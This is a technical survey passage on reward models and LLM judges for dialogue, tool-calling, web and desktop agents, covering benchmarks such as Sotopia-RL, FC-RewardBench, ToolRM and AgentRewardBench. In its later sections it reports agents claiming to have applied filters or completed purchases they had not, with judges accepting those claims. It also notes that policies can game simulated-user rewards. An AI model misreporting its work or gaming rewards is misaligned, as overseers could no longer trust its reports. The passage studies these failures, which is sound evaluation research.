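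Comparing alternative replies at every turn would be fairer, but *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional-support dialogue, explains that this soon becomes impossible. Trying four replies at each turn produces more than a million conversations after ten turns. MICA instead combines an immediate reward for each turn with the later rewards in the same conversation.

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to assign credit to individual utterances. It trains policies to negotiate, persuade and collaborate in role-plays between two characters, each with a private goal. After an episode ends, GPT-4o scores how well a character reached its goal and rates each utterance's contribution from 0 to 1. The utterance's label is the product of the two, so a contribution of 0.5 in an episode scored 8 gets a label of 4. A reward model then learns to predict each label using only the utterance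 and the conversation before it.

Yu and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the score on 14 difficult scenarios. They used each reward model both to train a policy and to pick the best of several replies from a policy that had only learned to imitate GPT-4o. The figures are goal scores out of 10:

| Labels for the reward model | Trained policy | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 6.76 |
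| Full episode score for every utterance | 5.61 | 6.79 |
| Full score for one utterance, zero for the rest | 6.64 | 7.07 |
| Shares that add up to the episode score | 6.74 | 7.20 |
| Separate contribution for each utterance | 7.21 | 6.97 |
| The same, plus relationship and knowledge scores | 7.81 | 6.85 |

Rating each utterance's contribution separately raised the trained policy's score by 1.60 points compared with giving every utterance the full score. Most of that difference arose because the uniform labels left the policy worse than imitation. Separate ratings improved on imitation by 0.45 points, or by 1.05 with the two extra scores.

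The failure of the uniform labels is surprising. With enough data, a reward model trained to predict the final score from the conversation so far would learn the Q-value of the latest reply. But one score per episode is a very noisy measure of a single utterance, and GPT-4o's separate ratings of each utterance probably helped by reducing that noise. The drawback is that the policy inherits GPT-4o's mistakes about which utterances mattered.

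The best-of-N column shows why a reward model shouldn't be judged by a single use. The labels that produced the best trained policy gained only 0.09 points when the reward model selected replies, and shares that add up to the episode score did best there. The extra scores also made the agent worse at keeping secrets. Across all 90 scenarios, its score for this fell from −0.09 with imitation to −0.61, where zero is the best possible. An agent that learns to build relationships and exchange information may also reveal more than it should.

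Yu and colleagues' clearest result is that GPT-4o's utterance labels helped training only when GPT-4o could see how the conversation turned out. When it labelled each utterance with the whole episode in view, the trained policy scored 7.81. When it couldn't see the rest of the episode, the policy scored 6.69, slightly below imitation.

### Asking people to label each turn

Human labels for single turns would avoid relying on a language model's judgment, but the clinicians' turn labels in *DistressBench* had a kappa of only about 0.03. What that figure implies depends on the chance agreement, which is how often the raters would agree if they labelled at random with the same overall frequencies:

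kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The same low kappa can occur with very different levels of raw agreement. If two raters each call half the turns safe, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.03 means they agree on 51.5% of turns. If each calls 95% of turns safe, chance agreement is 90.5%, and the same kappa means they agree on about 91%. In DistressBench, for example, clinicians agreed on 86% of judgments about whether a final reply avoided moralising, but kappa was only 0.21 because nearly every reply passed.

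The benchmark doesn't give the raw agreement for the turn labels, so either case is possible, but the labels wouldn't be useful for training in either one. Even with 91% agreement, a second clinician would confirm only about 8% of the turns the first marked as unsafe, and unsafe turns are the ones a reward model most needs to recognise.

The comparison with the final turn, where kappa was 0.64, doesn't prove that earlier turns are inherently harder to judge, because the question changed along with the turn. The three clinicians rated 492 single turns as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, using no criteria specific to the conversation. For final turns, they answered yes-or-no questions written for each conversation, such as whether the reply named a suitable crisis line. MultiChallenge found a similar gap between general and specific criteria when a language model did the judging, even though all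 the replies came at the end of a conversation.

Agreement may therefore be much better in other kinds of dialogue, or with specific questions for each turn. It is easier to judge whether an assistant quoted the right refund policy than whether a message to a person in crisis was safe. But specific questions only help if the person writing them knows what matters at that turn. When the assistant asks a clarifying question, what matters may depend on an answer the user hasn't yet given. The instructions for the turn labels supplied the conversation history but not the later turns, much as with the labels that failed in Sotopia-RL.

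DistressBench avoids the problem by scoring only the final reply, because that is what the user is left with. Crediting anything the assistant did right in any turn would mark 13.5% more criteria as met. The clinicians' labels match the final-reply rule better, but DistressBench notes that this doesn't independently support the rule, because the clinicians were told to grade the final reply.

### When real users don't behave like simulated ones

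In the worked example, asking was better because 90% of users gave a useful answer. If only two thirds did, the expected final score would fall to 0.57, the same as for guessing. Training with a simulated user who is more patient or better informed than real people would therefore lead a policy to ask too many questions. CollabLLM's simulated user is given the problem to be solved, so it can usually answer, whereas a real user may not know which option they need.

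Wu and colleagues reply that sampling conversations with people during training would be too expensive, and that they instruct the simulator to copy the user's style and show typical user behaviour. For writing tasks, their study with real users is a more convincing reply. For code and maths, training and testing both use the same kind of simulated user, so the results can't show whether simulated users differ from real ones.

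Yu and colleagues tested how much the gain depended on the partner by changing the model that played the other character in the role-play. Against the usual partner, the imitation model, Sotopia-RL scored 0.99 points more than imitation. The gain was 1.48 with GPT-4o as the partner, 0.76 with Qwen2.5-72B, 0.38 with DeepSeek-v3 and 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Changing the judge mattered less, with gains between 0.86 and 1.49 across five judges. They conclude that the policy didn't merely exploit one partner or judge. The gains were positive every time, but their size depended heavily on the partner. The version trained only on the goal score did worse than imitation against DeepSeek-v3.

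Human raters confirmed part of the improvement. They gave the goal-only version 5.80 and an earlier method without utterance labels 5.41, a gain close to the one GPT-4o measured. Adding the relationship and knowledge scores raised the human rating by only 0.09 points, while GPT-4o's rose by 0.60. The evidence therefore seems stronger for dividing credit among utterances than for adding the extra scores.

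Simulated users can also supply the reward. In *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark and training method for emotional conversations, the simulator updates the user's emotional state after each reply, and the policy earns credit for every improvement. If a sympathetic phrase improves that state too easily, the policy will learn to repeat the phrase. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* also bases credit on a simulated user's next reaction, but has a separate reward for the final state of a database, which a program can check. An agent that pleases the simulated user without changing the booking would still miss the reward for completing the task.

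Developers could check this more directly by asking real users the policy's clarifying questions and measuring what share answer usefully. They could then compare that share with the simulator's and correct the reward before training.

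## FC-RewardBench and the two ToolRMs: scoring tool calls

An agent acts by writing tool calls, short pieces of structured text that name a function and give values for its parameters. FC-RewardBench tests how well reward models judge such calls. One call in the benchmark sets the parameter player_count to 5 instead of the correct value, 6. The format is valid and the wording doesn't look careless, but the program that receives the call will use the wrong number.

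A reward model trained on chat preferences can often rank two replies by surface features, so it may not have learned to notice that digit. The correct and incorrect calls here have the same length, tone and structure. Small errors also matter less in prose, where a reader can often work out what the writer meant. The sample prompt in IBM's *ToolRM* contains a subtler case. The user gives a height of 5 feet 10 inches, and the call passes 68 to a field that takes inches. The right value is 70, so a reward model has to convert the height to find the error.

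### What FC-RewardBench contains

IBM published FC-RewardBench in September 2025. It has 1,500 items, each with a catalogue of tools, a user request, a correct call and an incorrect one. The requests and correct calls come from the single-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool use. For the incorrect calls, Agarwal and colleagues gave the requests to 25 models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, kept the outputs that differed from BFCL's answer, and sampled one per request. The errors are therefore ones that models really make:

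| Error in the incorrect call | Items |
|---|---|
| Wrong parameter value | 650 |
| Wrong function name | 403 |
| Wrong number of functions | 245 |
| Missing optional parameter | 78 |
| Missing required parameter | 45 |
| Wrong parameter type | 43 |
| Unexpected parameter | 21 |
| Wrong output format | 15 |

The last four rows make up 8% of the items. An ordinary program could catch these errors by checking the call against the catalogue, but catching wrong values requires a judge that understands the request.

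Two set-ups of the same 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 687 of the 1,500 incorrect calls, so the pool of 25 models is less varied than its size suggests. They probably account for so many because a model that small fails on many requests that the others get right.

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, choosing ones that did well on *RewardBench*. That benchmark covers chat, reasoning and safety, and some of its pairs test whether a model can spot a bug or a wrong fact, but it doesn't cover tool calls. They also tested six large open-weight models as LLM judges, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. All six judges scored above 80%. The eight reward models were inconsistent and mostly did worse. IBM's own ToolRM reward models with 14 and 7 billion parameters took the top two places. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter version beat gpt-oss-120B,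 a judge 80 times its size.

ToolRM had an advantage on this test, though. Its training data contain incorrect calls from 11 models, and those same models generated 1,088 of the benchmark's 1,500 incorrect calls. Unlike the other reward models and the judges, ToolRM was trained on many examples of these models' mistakes, although on different requests.

### How IBM trained ToolRM

Agarwal and colleagues built the training data the same way as the benchmark. They took requests and reference calls from three public datasets, had the 11 models attempt the requests, and kept one incorrect output per request. This gave 180,000 pairs, of which 85,000 are single-turn, 85,000 come from longer dialogues, and 10,000 have requests that can't be met with the available information, so the right response is to make no call.

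Many models have already trained on these public datasets and might reproduce memorised answers. To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the names of functions and parameters with random strings and reordered the entries in each tool's description. A model can't recognise a function such as book_flight once it has been renamed, so it has to work out from the description what the function does.

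ToolRM is a scalar reward model built on Qwen2.5-Instruct. It reads the tool catalogue, the conversation and the proposed call. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus a reward-centering term, the squared-sum penalty from *Helping or Herding?*:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) + η × ( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )², with η = 0.01

Scores of 41 and 39 have the same Bradley–Terry loss as scores of 1 and −1. The added term is 0.01 × 80² = 64 in the first case and 0 in the second, so training moves the two scores to opposite sides of zero. The paper gives this term a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would push the scores away from zero. A reimplementation should subtract the term from that objective, or add it to a loss as above.

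The centering term could matter only when ToolRM's scores are compared across different requests. Agarwal and colleagues make such comparisons when they filter training data, but they don't test ToolRM without the term.

### Choosing among 32 calls

The main practical test was best-of-32, in which the reward model picks one of 32 sampled answers. Small generators gained the most. Averaged over five tool-calling benchmarks outside BFCL, ToolRM-14B raised Qwen3-0.6B from 39.5% to 64.4%, slightly above Qwen3-32B with greedy decoding (63.8%). Qwen3-8B gained 6.8 points, and the 32-billion-parameter xLAM-2, a model specialised in tool calls, gained 2.1. The small generator does not necessarily need less compute than the large one, because each answer requires 32 samples and 32 scores from a 14-billion-parameter reward model.

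BFCL reports multi-turn tasks separately, and there the picture is less favourable (accuracy in per cent, with ToolRM-14B choosing):

| Generator | Overall, greedy | Overall, best-of-32 | Multi-turn, greedy | Multi-turn, best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.7 | 61.1 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 67.1 | 26.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.2 | 70.6 | 38.3 | 39.6 |
| xLAM-2-1B | 54.1 | 57.3 | 35.1 | 34.3 |
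| xLAM-2-3B | 64.7 | 66.7 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| xLAM-2-8B | 71.1 | 72.5 | 67.0 | 61.6 |
| xLAM-2-32B | 76.3 | 76.5 | 65.3 | 63.3 |

ToolRM improved single-turn accuracy for every generator in the table, but multi-turn accuracy fell for all four xLAM-2 models, by as much as 5.4 points. This may be because BFCL checks multi-turn tasks partly by the state of the simulated system after the calls, such as which files exist. ToolRM's input includes the conversation but not that state. Agarwal and colleagues suggest adding the state of the tools and environment to the training data.

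The selection reduced Qwen3-1.7B's total errors on single-turn tasks from 742 to 573. Wrong parameter values, the largest group, fell from 321 to 231. Malformed outputs fell from 86 to 34, although a parser could have rejected those without a reward model. But calls made when no tool was suitable rose from 185 to 210. Only about one in 18 training pairs shows a case where making no call is right, which may be too few to teach ToolRM to prefer making no call in such cases.

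Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether FC-RewardBench predicts these gains, since running best-of-32 on every benchmark takes a lot of compute. They correlated 11 reward models' FC-RewardBench scores with the accuracy each produced. Across six generators, the correlation averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.94. However, three of the 11 reward models are ToolRMs, and their lead on both measures may account for much of the correlation. It is therefore weaker evidence of how well the benchmark would separate two ordinary reward models with similar scores.

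### Filtering training data

ToolRM can also select examples for training a policy. Agarwal and colleagues collected 16,000 tool-use examples, scored them with ToolRM-14B and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the higher-scoring half. Llama then averaged 62.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 61.0% after training on all 16,000 examples, 58.4% after training on a random half, and 54.0% without fine-tuning.

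The results behind the average are uneven. Most of the advantage over the full dataset comes from the two parts of API-Bank, a test of tool use in dialogue, where fine-tuning on everything made Llama worse. On the first part, Llama scored 67.9% before fine-tuning, 57.4% after training on the full dataset and 63.7% after training on the selected half. On NexusRaven, another benchmark, Llama scored 3.5 points lower after training on the selected half than after training on the full dataset. The filter seems to have helped more by limiting the damage from fine-tuning than by teaching the model anything new. Much of the improvement over the model before fine-tuning also comes from Seal-Tools, where scores rose from about 38% to 74%, and Seal-Tools supplied some of the training examples.

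### A second ToolRM, for turns within a dialogue

A month after IBM's paper, *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presented another family of reward models, also called ToolRM. The team, from the University of Macau, Alibaba and other institutions, is unrelated to the MUSIC group, whose first author is also named Li. These generative models read a dialogue and two candidates for the agent's next message, reason about both and choose the better one.

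The data come from seven public collections of tool-use dialogues. Li and colleagues cut each dialogue at every assistant message, which gave about 119,000 items, each with a history and a reference reply. They dropped items where the reference call was malformed or the next message showed that the call had failed. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then replied to each history, and a program scored their replies against the reference.

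A reply scores 0 if it has the wrong number of calls or repeats a call exactly. Otherwise the program takes each reference call, finds the most similar call to the same function in the reply, and computes

similarity = number of parameters with identical values / number of different parameters in either call

The reply's score is the average over the reference calls. Suppose the reference books a hotel with city = Paris, date = 3 May and guests = 2. The reply has the same city and number of guests, but gives the date as 4 May and adds breakfast = yes. Two of the four parameters match, so it scores 0.5. If neither the reference nor the reply contains any calls, the score is 1.

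Li and colleagues removed histories for which every sampled reply scored 1, because they offer no contrast, and those for which no reply did, because the reference may be faulty. They paired replies with different scores and selected 30,000 pairs, balancing the data sources and the sizes of the score gaps and favouring complex cases with many calls and parameters. The preferred reply only has to score higher than the other, so it can also contain errors.

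An earlier attempt to train a model to predict the scores directly failed because the model learned to reproduce the distribution of scores in the training data instead of analysing the calls. Comparing pairs gives a simpler training signal. The model is trained with GRPO, the group-based method also applied to conversations. It writes eight judgments of each pair and gets a reward of 1 for each correct choice and 0 for each wrong one. This requires no example explanations for the model to imitate. Half of the pairs appear in reversed order so that the model can't gain by favouring a position.

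Choosing the 30,000 pairs at random lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, and removing the written evaluation criteria from the prompt lowered it by 3.2 points. Accuracy was highest with 30,000 pairs and lower with 40,000. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger set containing simpler cases on average.

### TRBench-BFCL and its two scoring rules

Li and colleagues considered FC-RewardBench too easy for strong reward models and limited to single turns. Their benchmark, TRBench-BFCL, has 2,983 pairs from 1,397 BFCL tasks. The incorrect calls come from seven strong tool-calling models, among them GPT-4o, OpenAI o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the multi-turn part, each pair consists of all the reference calls for one turn and all the calls from a model that got that turn wrong.

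The results for a selection of models are as follows (accuracy in per cent, weighted by the number of pairs):

| Model | Kind | All pairs | Multi-turn pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | LLM judge | 59.4 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 59.9 | 39.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | LLM judge | 64.2 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training | LLM judge | 57.6 | 33.5 |
| The same model trained as ToolRM | Generative | 71.9 | 52.1 |
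| Skywork-Critic-70B | Generative | 60.3 | 47.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | Scalar | 70.2 | 59.8 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Scalar | 71.2 | 61.2 |

A 4-billion-parameter ToolRM beat every general judge, all from 2025 or earlier, and training raised its score by 14.3 points. The two scalar models had no special training on tool calls, but they came within 2 points of it and beat it on multi-turn pairs.

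The scalar and generative figures aren't directly comparable. As in *Amulet*, a generative model had to choose the correct call in both orders of presentation to count as right, while a scalar model only had to score the correct call higher. If a generative model is right in both orders on a share c of the pairs, its accuracy averaged over the two orders lies between c and (1 + c)/2, depending on how many of its other verdicts changed with the order. ToolRM's 52.1% on multi-turn pairs could therefore mean an average accuracy from 52% to 76%, and Claude's 41.0% could mean one from 41% to about 70%.

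Li and colleagues suggest that scalar models may generalise better to tool use than generative ones that lack targeted training. The scoring rule could explain some of that difference. It could also explain part of ToolRM's gain, since training on pairs in both orders should make verdicts more consistent even if the model is no better at evaluating the calls. Reporting how often each judge changed its verdict would settle both questions.

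The scalar results also qualify IBM's finding that chat-trained reward models do poorly on tool calls. Skywork-Reward-8B, one of the eight that Agarwal and colleagues tested, got 83% of the simple single-call pairs right and 92% of those that need several calls at once. It got 59.8% of the multi-turn pairs right, which is much closer to guessing.

ToolRM's gains over an untrained judge were smaller when it was used to improve a policy's replies. Li and colleagues tested it on 823 tasks from ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the policy. Choosing the best of 16 replies with ToolRM gave accuracy 3.2 points higher than a single reply and 1.3 points higher than choosing with the untrained judge. When the policy revised a reply using ToolRM's criticism, accuracy rose by 11.4 points, compared with 9.4 points using the untrained judge's. ToolRM's clearer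 advantage was that its critiques were shorter, averaging 1,111 tokens compared with 3,211.

The version published in July 2026 under the title *ToolRM* reports accuracy gains of up to 17.94% and shows that the same data can train scalar reward models. It also uses ToolRM to train policies with reinforcement learning.

### When a different call is also correct

Both ToolRMs learn from comparisons with a reference call, but many tasks have more than one good solution. An agent asked to book a table might first check the restaurant's opening hours. If the reference doesn't include that check, Li and colleagues' program scores the reply 0 for having the wrong number of calls, the same score as for calling the wrong function. "NYC" and "New York" count as different values even if the tool accepts both. IBM's procedure is equally strict, since it uses any output that deviates from the reference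 as an example of an incorrect call.

Li and colleagues remove histories for which none of the five models matched the reference, which takes out some of the worst cases. But when two models follow the reference and three choose an equally good route, those three replies can still appear in pairs as the worse answer. The single-turn part of BFCL lists several acceptable answers where they exist, so the labels in the two benchmarks should be better than those in the training data.

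Developers still use reference matching to train policies directly. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses this reward:

reward = max(0, 0.2 × format + 0.3 × names + 0.5 × arguments − 0.1 × extra calls)

Here "format" is 1 if the output is a valid list of calls, and the whole reward is 0 if it isn't. "Names" and "arguments" are the shares that match the reference. The restaurant agent would now get 0.9 instead of 0, so a harmless extra step lowers the reward only slightly. The study also measures its results with this scoring function. This keeps training and testing consistent, but a policy that learns to copy patterns in the reference will look like one that has become better at using tools.

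### When a correct call is part of a failed task

A tool call can also match the reference perfectly in an attempt that goes wrong elsewhere. Ma, Yang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe how, in training with outcome rewards alone, a correct call can lose credit because the final answer was wrong. A reward for each call avoids that, but it doesn't measure whether the agent completed the task. If every call in a 20-step task is right 95% of the time and any error makes the task fail, the agent succeeds in only 36% of attempts. Real agents do better when they can notice and repair errors, and then the quality of the repair matters more than the number of correct calls.

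Neither ToolRM learns much about how a model repairs its own mistakes. In Li and colleagues' data, the history before each candidate comes from a curated dialogue, not from the model that writes the candidate, so the candidate rarely has to respond to that model's earlier mistakes. Both candidates also share the history, so the score of the earlier calls cancels out, as it does in last-turn chat pairs. Plan-RewardBench therefore has reward models compare complete attempts, including the agent's own errors.

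## AgentRewardBench and CUARewardBench: judging web and desktop agents against expert labels

A user asks a web agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent finds the right box and adds it to the cart, but stops without buying it. The task fails even though every action the agent took was correct.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, April 2025) measures how well LLM judges can tell whether an agent has completed its task, by comparing their verdicts with expert labels. (Agent-RewardBench, with a hyphen, is a different benchmark from June 2025.) AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 trajectories from 351 tasks in five existing test sets. WebArena and VisualWebArena use self-hosted shopping sites, forums and similar websites. AssistantBench uses the live web, while WorkArena and WorkArena++ use ServiceNow, a platform for office workflows. The agents ran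 on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-VL.

Six researchers who work on web agents reviewed the agents' screenshots, actions and written reasoning. They labelled whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. A second expert also labelled the GPT-4o agent's WebArena trajectories, and the two experts agreed on success 89.3% of the time, a kappa of about 0.78. Agreement was measured only for this agent on this test set.

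### Judges accept failures, and rules reject successes

The judges see one trajectory at a time, so pairwise accuracy doesn't apply. Lù and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted trajectories that really succeeded, and recall, the share of real successes that the evaluator accepted (both in per cent):

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Official rules of each test set | 83.8 | 55.9 |
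| GPT-4o, page structure | 69.8 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| AER, an earlier method, screenshot | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, page structure | 64.3 | 89.8 |
| NNetNav, an earlier method | 52.5 | 82.4 |

None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. The official rules were more precise but missed 44% of the successes. Each task has its own rule, which may require an exact answer or a particular final web address. In one WebArena task, the agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails because the rule accepts only the name. A rule can also reject an agent for finding a different listing that meets the request just as well.

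How much this matters depends on the tasks. On WorkArena, the rules accepted 34 of 37 successes and no failures, but on AssistantBench they accepted only one of eight successes. A recorded failure may also result from an impossible task or an outdated reference answer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) separates these cases from real agent failures and from correct results that the checker rejected.

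Errors of this kind can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, the experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. The rates were 25.6% and 29.5% under the rule-based evaluation, and 50.0% and 52.6% with GPT-4o as the judge. Both automatic methods therefore put Qwen2.5-VL ahead, though only by two or three successes out of 78 attempts per agent.

### Why 70% precision can become 40%

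At 69.8% precision, about 30 of every 100 trajectories that the GPT-4o judge accepts are failures. A developer who fine-tunes an agent on the accepted trajectories would be teaching it those failures too. The proportion also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all attempts that succeed:

precision = recall × s / [ recall × s + f × (1 − s) ]

Here s is the base rate and f is the false-positive rate, the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, count 356 successes among AgentRewardBench's 1,302 trajectories, a base rate of 27%. Out of 1,000 such attempts, 270 succeed and the judge accepts 224 of them. A precision of 69.8% then means that it also accepts about 97 of the 730 failures, so f is about 13%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision changes with the base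 rate as follows:

| Successes per 1,000 attempts | Accepted successes | Accepted failures | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 416 | 67 | 86% |
| 270 | 224 | 97 | 70% |
| 100 | 83 | 120 | 41% |
| 50 | 42 | 126 | 25% |

When only one attempt in ten succeeds, most of the trajectories the judge accepts are failures, even though its error rates are unchanged. Success rates this low occur on new or difficult tasks, where developers most need a substitute for human labels.

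In practice, recall and the false-positive rate also vary between sets of tasks. The GPT-4o judge had a precision of 63.0% on both VisualWebArena and WorkArena++, although 29% of attempts succeeded on VisualWebArena and 15% on WorkArena++. The published figures imply that it accepted about 20% of the failures on VisualWebArena and about 6% on WorkArena++. But it also missed 44% of the successes on WorkArena++. Developers therefore need a false-positive rate measured on their own kind of task, because they can't assume that precision on one set of tasks will hold on another.

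Some judges add little to a simple baseline that accepts every attempt in which the agent stopped by itself. Rosset and colleagues report that 52.4% of the 595 such attempts were successes, compared with 6.2% of the 707 that ran out of steps. The baseline would therefore have 52.4% precision and 88% recall. NNetNav, which has a language model summarise the changes from page to page, did no better than this baseline on the test part of the benchmark.

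The expert labels are also open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 trajectories that the experts had labelled as successes and considered eight of them failures. In one, the task asked for an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one with a mobile screenshot. Rosset and colleagues call this a false-positive rate of about 27%, but it is the share of accepted trajectories that were wrong, or 1 minus precision in the terms used here.

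### What the judge sees, and what it believes

Lù and colleagues varied the input to a judge based on GPT-4o mini. It always read the goal and the agent's actions and reasoning. They added the final screenshot, the final page's accessibility tree (a text outline of its elements), both, or neither (in per cent):

| Added input | Precision, success | Recall, success | Recall, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
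| Screenshot | 64.5 | 78.3 | 18.5 |
| Page structure | 61.5 | 86.1 | 46.4 |
| Both | 62.1 | 81.7 | 16.8 |
| Neither | 60.7 | 73.9 | 59.1 |

Giving the judge both the screenshot and the page structure did not combine their advantages. Lù and colleagues conclude that the extra information distracts the judge. The repetition result supports this, since the judge found the most loops when it saw only the list of actions. However, the differences in precision are small enough to be due to chance, and for the larger GPT-4o judge, the page structure gave slightly higher precision than the screenshot.

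More strikingly, precision was only about 4 points lower when the judge was not given the final page. The judge seems to rely heavily on the agent's own account. Similarly, the maths reward models that Xu and colleagues tested did well without the question.

The errors that Lù and colleagues examined fit this explanation. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened a product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then claimed the filter was in place, and the judge repeated the claim. In the cereal example, the judge said the agent had bought the box.

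A judge can still be wrong when it has a screenshot. In one case, an agent that had to report a driving time brought it up on the screen but then declared the task impossible. The time appeared in the screenshot, and the judge passed the attempt, although the agent never gave the user an answer.

### Side effects

The judges were far worse at detecting side effects than at detecting success. The GPT-4o judge given the page structure found 91.7% of the trajectories that experts had marked as having side effects, but its precision was 7.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest precision, about 14%, but found less than half of those trajectories.

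This is partly because side effects are rare. The reported recall figures imply that experts marked them in only 72 of the 1,106 test trajectories, so flagging every trajectory would give a precision of 6.5%, barely below GPT-4o's. GPT-4o must have flagged more than three quarters of all trajectories. The question may also be too broad, because almost any detour involves an unnecessary action that "could" have side effects. An agent penalized for each flag would mostly learn to avoid harmless exploration.

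Checking logs is a more direct way to find some harmful actions. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' tool calls and server records with 125 rules for forbidden actions. A plain LLM judge missed 44% of the safety violations that a combination of rules and judges detected. That combination was the reference, so the comparison doesn't count violations that only the plain judge detected. Someone also has to anticipate a harmful action to write a rule for it, which is easier for deleting a customer's records than for adding an unwanted item to a shopping cart.

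### CUARewardBench: outcomes and single steps

*CUARewardBench* (Tencent Youtu-Agent Team, October 2025) is a benchmark with human labels for both outcomes and single steps. A computer-using agent (CUA) operates desktop software through screenshots, clicks and typing.

The trajectories come from OSWorld, a test set of desktop tasks in programs such as LibreOffice, GIMP and VS Code. Seven agents with success rates between 26% and 51% produced them. The benchmark has 272 labelled trajectories, 139 of them successes, and 346 labelled steps, 182 good and 164 bad. Every trajectory has fewer than 25 steps, and the benchmark excludes tasks that no agent or nearly every agent could do.

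A step is good if it raises the probability that the agent will complete the task, and bad if it lowers it. Lang and colleagues use the same idea to assign credit to replies in a conversation. Annotators estimated the effect by eye and labelled only key steps, which were good steps that helped a lot without being obvious and bad steps that did serious damage while looking reasonable.

The team tested seven vision-language models as reward models, most of them with two prompts for each task. The table gives each model's accuracy with its better prompt (in per cent):

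| Model | Outcomes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V-106B | 82.0 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.5 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 75.4 | 64.0 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 73.2 | 61.6 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 69.9 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1 | 55.8 |
| SE-WSM-7B | 54.8 | 54.9 |

Always answering "success" would score 51% on outcomes, and always answering "good" would score 53% on steps. The best model was well above these baselines on outcomes but only 15 points above on steps. Part of the gap arises because the annotators looked for deceptive steps when choosing which ones to label. A newer benchmark, CUAStepBench, avoids this because it has labels for every step. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses it alongside CUARewardBench to test process reward models.

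Showing the model what happened after a step made little difference to its accuracy. GLM-4.5V scored 67.9% when the prompt stopped at the step being judged and 66.9% when it included the whole trajectory. With the whole-trajectory prompt, the model accepted fewer bad steps but rejected more good ones. The prompts also differed in their instructions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of hindsight, which clearly helped when GPT-4o labelled utterances for Sotopia-RL.

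Training on computer use did not reliably produce a better evaluator. GUI-Owl-32B, which was built on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored lower than that model on both tasks and wrote much shorter reasoning. SE-WSM-7B, the only model tested that was trained specifically as a computer-use reward model, had learned from 860 trajectories on 43 tasks in Chrome.

The team examined 53 of GLM-4.5V's errors on outcomes:

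- Reasoning errors accounted for 36%. In one case the model recognised that the agent had set the decimal separator correctly, then talked itself out of the right verdict.
- Visual errors accounted for 30%. The model passed an attempt to strike through a line although the last few characters had no strike-through.
- Misread actions accounted for 17%. The model inferred the action from two successive screenshots and missed, for example, that the agent had clicked "OK".
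- Missing knowledge of the software accounted for 15%. The model accepted magnifying the whole screen when the user had asked for larger text.

Reasoning could not have prevented the remaining error, because the task was to compress an image to under 600 KB and no screenshot showed the file size.

### The unanimous ensemble and its missing verdicts

The two outcome prompts led to different kinds of error. GLM-4.5V's precision rose from 76.8% with the more lenient prompt to 82.9% with the stricter one, but its negative predictive value, the share of its rejections that were correct, fell from 90.4% to 77.6%. Negative predictive value matters in reinforcement learning because the policy also learns from attempts that the reward model rejects.

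The team's method, Unanimous Prompt Ensemble, combines three evaluations of each trajectory. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and GLM-4.5V judge it with the strict prompt, and GLM-4.5V judges it again with the lenient one. The trajectory counts as a success if all three accept it and as a failure if all three reject it. Otherwise the ensemble gives no verdict.

Precision on outcomes rose to 89.8% and negative predictive value to 93.3%. These figures cover only about 178 of the 272 trajectories, because the voters disagreed on the other 35%. A majority vote of the same three produced a verdict for every trajectory and was correct in 83.1% of cases. For steps, a similar ensemble reached 81.7% precision and 85.1% negative predictive value but produced no verdict for 55% of steps.

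Discarding a third of the trajectories may be acceptable when new ones are easy to generate, but the discarded ones are probably the hard cases, from which an agent might learn most. The team has not tested the ensemble in training. It chose the combination of models and prompts after seeing how they performed on this benchmark, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

The gap between the desktop ensemble's 89.8% precision and the web judges' 70% doesn't show that desktop judges are much better, because precision depends on the share of attempts that succeed. About half of CUARewardBench's trajectories are successes. At that rate, the GPT-4o web judge would have a precision of about 86% on its own. If only 10% of attempts succeeded, the ensemble's precision would fall to about 48%.

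### Verifiers in 2026

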